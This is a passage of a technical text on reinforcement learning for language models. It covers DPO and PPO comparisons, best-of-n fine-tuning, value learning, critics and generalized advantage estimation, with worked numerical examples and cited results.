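### What a strong pretrained policy changed

After supervised fine-tuning, a large pretrained model already gives reasonable answers to many prompts, and its samples vary in quality. Their rewards therefore vary too, which avoids the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues described. The vocabulary is still large, but the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, and a policy gradient method doesn't have to evaluate tokens it doesn't sample.

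If Choshen and colleagues were right, reinforcement learning should help strong models more than weak ones. Experiments on code fit that prediction. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. They measured the share of introductory problems that at least one of five sampled programs solved. PPO changed this share from 30.0% to 29.4% for the model with 7 billion parameters, from 33.7% to 36.4% at 13 billion, and from 38.6% to 44.4% at 34 billion.

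The same pattern appears in much smaller models in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained with SGRPO, a critic-free policy-gradient method, solved 32.45% of the problems. This was slightly fewer than with the best methods that trained on fixed data, and SGRPO cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, the SGRPO model solved 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning, the largest gain of any method at that size. The paper's explanation is that the larger model produced enough correct solutions for each improvement to lead to further improvement. Both studies used automatic checks, and larger models differ from smaller ones in more than their initial success rate, so this is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

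### Learning a value for every possible token

Value-based methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the final reward to expect after adding token $a$ to the text $s$ and then continuing as well as possible. If the only reward comes at the end, the correct values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$. For a token that ends the answer, $Q$ is simply the answer's reward. Training adjusts the network until both sides agree, and the model then generates text by favouring tokens with high values. Since the equation holds for any token in any text, old answers from any model or person can serve as training data. A policy gradient needs fresh samples or a correction for the age of its data.

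The difficulty is that the maximum of many noisy value estimates tends to be too high. Suppose that each of 32,000 possible next tokens has a true value of 0.5 and that the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.9, because the maximum selects the token with the largest positive error. Training then copies this overestimate into the value of the preceding token. Most of the 32,000 tokens never follow that text in the data, so nothing corrects their estimates.

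Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) designed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) to avoid this. Instead of taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary, ILQL estimates the upper end of the values among tokens that occur in the data. It also keeps an ordinary language model, $\pi_{\text{data}}$, trained by imitation on that data, and uses the values only to shift its probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]\big)$$

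Here $V(s)$ is the value of the text so far and $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift. A token whose value exceeds $V(s)$ becomes more likely. The method can learn from recorded conversations without generating text during training, which is useful when live interaction is expensive.

Pretraining gives a language model a usable policy but no estimates of future reward, which the value layers have to learn from the reward data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add a more basic objection for the case in which the policy maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for varied output. The value of a token is then

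$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

and the best policy chooses each token with probability proportional to $e^{Q^{\star}}$. Take two possible first tokens, one leading to answers with rewards 1 and 0 and the other to answers with rewards 2 and −2. Their values are log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31 and log(e² + e⁻²) ≈ 2.02, so the best policy picks the second token 67% of the time. A reward model only has to judge the four finished answers. The value function has to sum up everything that could follow each token, and once it has done so, the best policy follows at once. Learning it is therefore as hard as learning the policy directly.

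### Fine-tuning on the best of several answers

A simpler approach samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it as if a person had written it. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a version by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), repeats this cycle with new samples from the improved model.

The three-token policy from the gradient calculations shows how fast this can work. Its tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2. The best of four draws is token 3 with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590, token 1 with probability 0.402 and token 2 with probability 0.008. A model that imitated these selections perfectly would raise its expected reward from 0.90 to 1.58. A second round would raise the probability of token 3 to 0.972.

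The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no critic and no KL estimate, and sampling can run separately from training. The method still learns from the model's own answers and, like REINFORCE, treats the reward as a black box. In effect, it is a crude policy gradient in which the best answer has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

Those weights waste information because the program generates four answers but learns from only one. A policy gradient with a baseline also lowers the probability of answers that scored below average, whereas with these weights they lose probability only because another answer gains it. If all four samples are bad, the method still trains the model to produce the least bad one. If all four are equally good, it trains on an arbitrary choice and reduces variety for no benefit. It is also unlikely to find a good answer that the policy rarely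 samples, since an answer with probability 0.001 appears among four samples only about 0.4% of the time. Later comparisons with the critic-free method RLOO included this approach.

Developers can also skip training and select the best sample when the model is used. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, sampled 16 answers from a 13-billion-parameter model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On tasks that required longer answers, this raised average performance by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. But answering each question then takes 16 times as much computation, while PPO and best-of-several fine-tuning generate their extra samples only once, during training.

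### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed both the sampling and the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss similar to the one used to train reward models.

Its derivation begins with the penalised objective, whose best possible policy has a known form, as Zeng and colleagues also show in their account of choice models:

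$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible answer, so no one can compute it for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, gives the DPO loss:

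$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If $m$ stands for the expression in the large brackets, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

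A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so $m$ is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

In the example about the blue sky, the reward model scored answer A 1.0 higher than B. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy's ratio of A's probability to B's would be e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the reference model's. With β at 1, the factor would be 2.7. A small β therefore requires very large changes in relative probability, even when labelers would prefer A only 73% of the time.

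The loss also leaves some of the policy undetermined. With β at 0.1, $m$ is 0.2 if the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 1. It is also 0.2 if the preferred answer's falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. In the second case, both answers become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to answers that no one compared.

Xu and colleagues gave a minimal example of this kind. The reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for those two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^{\beta})$. It is lowest when $b$ is zero, so a policy that gives the first answer probability 0.1 and the third 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives the first. The penalised objective rules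 out the third answer because the reference model never produces it. They also proved that every policy PPO can reach by fully optimising a fitted reward model minimises the DPO loss, but not every policy that minimises the DPO loss can be reached this way.

The proof shows that bad policies can minimise the loss, but not that gradient descent finds them, and a real reference model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, though, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes on answers outside the data, but PPO sampled those answers during training, and the KL penalty then kept their probabilities low.

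### DPO against PPO

DPO spread quickly among developers of open models because it was easy to run and took less compute than PPO, which had been used to train ChatGPT. Two studies in 2024 tested whether PPO's added complexity was worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues used two sets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, and two sets of programming problems. HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SafeRLHF contains over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They tested plain DPO and an iterative form that samples new answers from the current model, labels them with a reward model or with program tests, and trains on the resulting pairs.

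| Test and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF: helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory: solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
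| CodeContests: solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows come from 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2, and the last two from the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. For CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten could be submitted after screening on public examples.

PPO's lead over DPO was moderate on conversation and much larger on code. With GPT-4 as the judge on HH-RLHF, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO and lost 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. On code, the model could no longer write working programs after plain DPO. Iterative DPO also left it worse than before, even though the test results used to label its preference pairs were nearly free of error.

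Experiments on SafeRLHF link DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the responses being compared and what the model would write itself. When the starting model had been trained on an unrelated set of instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO from the same start. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO, which trains on new samples from the model, raised it to 99.9%, although helpfulness stayed low.

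On APPS, the supervised model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than PPO, although the paper's abstract claims that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases. PPO's results also depended on careful setup. With a batch size of 64 and no adjustments, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%.

Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage on a broader range of abilities. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. Both methods used the same labelled comparisons, and PPO's reward model was trained only on them. Averaged over 11 benchmarks in six categories, the supervised model scored 56.8.

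| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO minus DPO, coding | PPO minus DPO, safety | PPO minus DPO, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

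PPO scored higher overall than DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Coding was the only category in which it scored higher on every dataset. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose comparisons made DPO's answers much less safe. PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness on four of the five datasets.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, training on the best of these five datasets instead of the worst raised the score by 6.3 points. Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts without labelled answers. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the model's score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the mixture tended to lower the overall average.

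### Why sampling during training helps

PPO differs from DPO in that it samples from the current policy, uses an explicit reward model and optimises a different loss. Swamy and colleagues separated these factors by using the DPO loss for both sides of their comparison and changing only the training data.

In theory, fitting a policy directly to human comparisons should give the same result as training a reward model on them and then using reinforcement learning. A policy can act as its own reward model, with the total log-probability of an answer as its score. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions, fitting it to the comparisons selects the function that best explains them, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy whose log-probabilities match that function. Fitting the policy directly selects the same function, so it produces the same policy.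 Swamy and colleagues proved this for training with an entropy bonus and, under further assumptions, with a reference model. More generally, all of the reward model's information about what people want comes from the comparisons, so its labels for new samples cannot add any.

The experiment used Pythia models and Stiennon and colleagues' task of summarising Reddit posts. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both versions started from the same supervised model, took the same number of gradient steps and used the same settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

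Swamy and colleagues then tested possible causes of the gap. Better control of drift from the reference model could not explain all of it, since both versions used the same regularisation. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. An online round still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a single model, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because reward models benefit more than policies do from varied comparisons.

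A separate reward model consistently predicted held-out comparisons better than a policy acting as its own reward model, even with the same starting point and data. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because a good summary may be easy to recognise but hard to write. A simple scoring function can then explain the comparisons, and simple functions take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for such a function, while offline training has to search all policies with the same limited data.

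If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. They tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, an online round added only about 1 point to the win rate, though this may be partly because such short summaries leave less room for one answer to beat another. In the other case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human summary. Computing it requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows the summary can copy it. The online round brought no improvement here. Another offline pass did raise the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

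A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good at choosing among the policy's samples as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. These tests are consistent with the explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they covered one main task and used fairly small models. The explanation supports learning a reward model and applying it to fresh samples, but it does not favour policy gradients over iterative DPO or best-of-several fine-tuning, which can also do this.

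### The case for training on fixed comparisons

For many projects, the advantage of online training does not justify the added complexity and computation. DPO needs no reward model or critic, and it avoids generating text during training, which is usually the slow part of online methods. Because its training answers are fixed, a program can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes offline preference training as often easier and more efficient than on-policy reinforcement learning. According to the survey, the main weakness of offline training is that it can learn only from comparisons already collected, which may not include the mistakes the model makes in its own answers.

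DPO's results can be good enough. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' study, DPO gained 4.2 points over the supervised model and PPO gained 5.4. A team with a limited budget might well get more from better comparison data than from switching algorithms. Modifying DPO's loss seems less promising. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tested 20 variants with five random seeds each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse, although at 7 billion parameters it had the highest accuracy of the offline methods. Those results again come from mathematics problems.

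Cost matters even more when a single answer takes many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, for which each attempt at a task is long and expensive. It samples several attempts at each task from a supervised model, pairs the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest, and uses about 21,000 such pairs for DPO. This approach generates the attempts once instead of running the agent throughout training.

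DPO is usually more stable than PPO, but repeated passes over the same comparisons can still carry the policy far from the reference model, because nothing in the DPO loss limits how far a single update can move it. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds PPO's clipping to the DPO loss to address this. On three preference datasets, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the paper reports accuracy similar to or better than that of DPO and two related offline methods, and much less drift over repeated passes.

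Other methods borrow a single part of online training. HyPO, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) discusses as a hybrid, learns preferences from fixed pairs and uses unlabeled samples from the current policy only to estimate that policy's KL divergence from the reference model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a separate preference model and uses its predicted probabilities as training targets, which are softer than a record of which answer won.

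## Training a critic to assign credit to tokens

With one score per answer and one baseline per prompt, a policy gradient gives the same advantage to the sentence that explains why the sky is blue and to an irrelevant aside. An actor-critic method is meant to distinguish them by predicting the final score after every token. It credits a token if the prediction rises and penalises it if the prediction falls.

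The quantity to predict is the value of the text so far. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens before token $t$. Its value under the current policy π is the average reward over all the ways the policy might finish the answer:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) \mid s_t\big]$$

The same half-finished proof has a higher value for a policy that can complete it than for one that can't, so values change during training. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it, minus the value before the choice. As Lambert notes, this has a simple form for text, because appending a given token always produces the same longer text. The advantage of any token except the last is therefore

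$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

and for the last token, the actual reward takes the place of $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that most reasoning steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems hardly changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer. In one solution, a single step supplied the key idea and the model always finished correctly after it, so a perfect critic would give that step nearly all the credit.

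### A language model that outputs a number

Like the reward model, the critic is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number rather than text. The output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a finished answer gives a prediction at every token.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, which already converts a prompt and an answer into a number on the right scale. When an automatic check replaces the reward model, developers usually initialize the critic from the supervised model and add a new output layer.

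Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used one network for both the policy and the critic. This saves memory, but training the critic then also changes the parameters that generate text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic separate parameters so that its updates could not damage the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, separate networks earned clearly more reward than a shared one. Separation also let them initialize the critic from the reward model, so some of the gain may come from a better starting point.

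Training a separate critic takes a lot of memory and computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its optimiser need 112 GB of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. Each training step also needs extra passes through the critic to make predictions and update it.

The training loss is the squared difference between each prediction and the total reward $G_t$ that followed. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

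$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. Squared error suits this purpose because the prediction that minimises it is the average outcome. If 70% of the continuations of a partial answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the best prediction is 0.7. However, the training data rarely contain the same partial answer twice. The critic gets a single outcome for each one, either 0 or 1, and can only arrive at 0.7 by generalising from similar texts.

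If the program applies the KL penalty token by token, each token has a small reward of its own, and the critic's target becomes the final score minus the penalties still to come.

PPO implementations often limit how far the critic's prediction can move during one round of updates. They calculate the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with a version that must stay within a fixed distance of the old one, and train on the larger error. Suppose the old prediction was 1.0, the target is 2.0 and the limit is 0.2. When the new prediction reaches 1.3, its squared error is 0.49, while the limited prediction of 1.2 has a squared error of 0.64. The loss uses 0.64, which no longer depends on the new prediction, so it stops moving the critic toward the target until the next round.

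The critic also has to keep up with a changing policy, so *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's.

### From prediction errors to advantages

The true values are unknown, so the program uses the critic's predictions $V$ in their place. The result is the temporal-difference residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

As before, the discount factor is 1 and, without a KL penalty, $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last, where it equals the final score. The value after the end of the answer is zero.

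Answer A about the blue sky has a final reward of 2.0. Suppose for simplicity that it has only four tokens. The critic predicts 1.0 from the prompt alone, then 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 after each of the first three tokens. The residuals for the four tokens are 0.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. By the critic's estimate, token 2 made the answer worse and token 3 more than made up for it.

Using a later prediction in place of the reward that the answer actually earned is known as bootstrapping. A program can also wait longer before relying on the critic. Adding up $k$ residuals cancels the predictions in between and gives an estimate that looks $k$ tokens ahead:

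$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \delta_{t+l} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

For the first token of answer A, the one-, two-, three- and four-token lookahead estimates are 0.2, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The last is the actual reward of 2.0 minus the critic's initial prediction of 1.0, and it uses no later predictions.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these estimates instead of choosing one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed it for simulated robots, building on earlier versions of the formula. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weights. If $D$ tokens remain, including the current one, then

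$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, \hat{A}_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} \text{ for } k < D, \qquad w_D = \lambda^{D-1}$$

With λ at 0.95, the four estimates for the first token get weights of 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and 0.8574, and their weighted average is 0.885.

Programs use a shorter formula. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Therefore

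$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The program starts at the last token and works backwards. For answer A with λ at 0.95, token 4 has an advantage of 0.4. Token 3 has 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 1.18, token 2 has −0.4 + 0.95 × 1.18 = 0.721, and token 1 has 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.721 = 0.885.

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction after it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
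|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.885 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.721 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 (actual reward) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The choice of λ matters most for token 2. At λ = 0, the update makes token 2 less probable because the critic's prediction fell after it. At λ = 1, the update makes it more probable because the answer scored 0.8 more than the critic had predicted before that token. If the critic is right, token 2 gets credit at λ = 1 that belongs to token 3.

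### Trading bias against variance

At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$. That prediction depends only on the text before token $t$, so it acts as a baseline. Even a completely wrong critic doesn't bias the gradient, although a bad critic makes it noisier. At any lower λ, the estimate also includes $V(s_{t+1})$ and later predictions, which depend on the chosen token, so their errors can bias the gradient.

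In an invented example of the difference, the first token is "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5. Answers that start with "a" earn an average reward of 0.6, and answers that start with "b" earn 0.4. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 from the prompt, but it then predicts 0.4 after "a" and 0.6 after "b", the reverse of the true averages.

With λ at 0, "a" has an advantage of −0.1 and "b" has +0.1. The gradient for the logit of "a" is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.05, while the true gradient is +0.05. More samples would reduce the noise in the estimate but would not correct its sign. With λ at 1, the average advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and the gradient is correct. Even if the critic predicted 5.0 from the prompt, the average advantages would be −4.4 and −4.6, and the average gradient would be the same because they would still differ by 0.2.

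With λ at 0.95, whether the gradient has the right sign depends on the length of the answer. Suppose the critic repeats its mistake at every token until the end. In the first token's advantage, the actual reward has a weight of $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens that follow, and the critic's predictions have the remaining weight. The gradient's sign changes from right to wrong when $n$ goes from 13 to 14.

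A lower λ reduces noise in the advantage estimates. If the critic is accurate, later residuals average zero whatever the current token was, so leaving them out removes noise without losing information. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and each contributes equally to the variance of the final score. At λ = 1, the first token's advantage contains all of that variance. At λ = 0.95, the variance contributed by later tokens shrinks by a factor of $0.95^2$ per step, so only about 1% of the total remains.

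Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than noise, because more samples can overcome noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are. They also show that a discount factor below 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. They explain the effect of λ by treating each residual as a new, more immediate reward. With a perfect critic, a token's whole effect appears in its own residual, so giving later residuals less weight adds no bias.

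Their experience with robots may not carry over to language models. A robot collects rewards throughout an episode, and the noise in them accumulates. RLHF usually gives one score within a limited range, so there is less noise to remove. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95 to train a model to write summaries. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 on mathematics problems, and 1 worked best.

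### Good overall fit, poor ranking of next steps

The benefits of a critic depend on its accuracy, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out. The usual measure is explained variance, which compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the returns:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always outputs the same number. A negative value means the predictions add variance instead of removing it. A value near or below zero is a clear warning that the critic predicts poorly, but a high value does not show that it can assign credit.

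A critic can have a high explained variance without any information about individual tokens. Suppose half the training prompts are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% success rate. A critic that distinguishes only between the two types of prompt predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token. The variance of the returns is 0.25 and that of the errors is 0.0475, so the explained variance is 0.81. At λ = 1, this critic gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and at λ = 0 it gives all the credit or blame to the last token.

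Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar weakness in a real critic. Explained variance in their PPO runs was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations from that point and averaging their rewards. The results below are for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

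The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to promising ones. Early in training, few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the estimated true value, but the share eventually rose to 65%. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from random choice. This test is more relevant to the policy update, because credit assignment depends on differences between possible continuations.

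The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, whereas later steps vary more. They did not test this explanation directly.

VinePPO drops the critic and estimates values by sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy generates nine new continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. If three of the nine continuations from the start of a step succeed, and six of the nine from its end do, every token in that step has an advantage of 0.33. Restarting from the middle of an episode is impossible in many robotics settings, but a language model only needs the partial answer as input.

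These estimates are noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an average of nine outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.17. But the noise averages out over many answers, so the gradient is unbiased even with a single continuation per step. A critic, by contrast, tends to repeat the same error on similar texts.

VinePPO scored higher than PPO on MATH and on the easier GSM8K problems. On MATH, a VinePPO training step took up to twice as long as a PPO step for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one-third for the smaller. Both methods used settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO, so PPO's lower scores were probably due to its poor critic.

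The answers in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and an automatic check scored them. A solution with ten steps needs 90 extra continuations. Answers with thousands of tokens would take much more computation, and in ordinary RLHF a reward model would have to score each continuation.

A generative critic, which writes its estimate as text, may also help. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that this kind of critic eventually outperforms the usual one with a numerical output layer.

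### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

A poor critic can also make the policy worse than it was before training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reason at length before answering. They used problems from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with artificial problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Following common RLHF practice, they set λ to 0.95 and initialized the critic from a reward model.

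Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The automatic check scored only the final answer, regardless of the response's length, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. On average, tokens near the beginning of a response had much higher advantages than tokens near the end.

Yuan and colleagues traced this pattern to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. The critic therefore predicts higher values as an answer nears completion, even if no token has improved it. Each token then has a small positive residual, and GAE computes a token's advantage by adding up the residuals from that token onward, with weights that decay by λ. If every residual were 0.01 and λ were 0.95, a token far from the end would have an advantage of about 0.2, while one with four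 tokens after it would have an advantage of about 0.045. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens led the policy to write shorter answers.

To correct it, they trained the critic before the policy. During this value pretraining, the frozen policy generates answers and the critic learns to predict their actual rewards. Training continues until the loss is low and the explained variance is high. With a pretrained critic, the answers no longer got shorter, which supports their explanation. A developer can check for the same problem by plotting the average advantage against token position before the first policy update.

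The loss during value pretraining fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and then began to learn which tokens mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy solved 20.6% of the AIME test problems with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150. They attribute the drop at 150 to overfitting, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 5 points could easily be chance.

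### Separate λ values for the critic and the policy

A pretrained critic can still develop errors later. Many PPO implementations train it towards $V(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$, with the same λ they use for the policy, and treat this target as a constant. At λ = 1, the target is the actual reward, which is 2.0 at every token of answer A. At λ = 0, the four targets are 1.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0, so only the last prediction is trained towards the reward, and each earlier one is trained towards the critic's own next prediction.

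With λ at 0.95, the problem appears only in longer answers. The reward's weight in the target is about 0.6% at a token 100 places before the end. Early in an answer with thousands of tokens, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions, and the reward does little to correct them.

Yuan and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy, which they call decoupled GAE. This makes the critic's targets noisier, but minimizing a squared error averages out much of the noise. They tested four values of λ for the policy while keeping the critic's at 1.

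| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The drop at λ = 1 conflicts with Kazemnejad and colleagues' preference for that value. Their model's answers were much shorter, so there may have been less noise to remove. Yuan and colleagues had also improved their critic, which reduces the bias from relying on it.

They go too far, though, in claiming that any value function can be used with any λ without adding bias. The prediction used as the baseline adds none, but when λ is below 1, the estimate also includes later predictions, which add the bias that Schulman and colleagues described. Decoupling helps by making those predictions more accurate.

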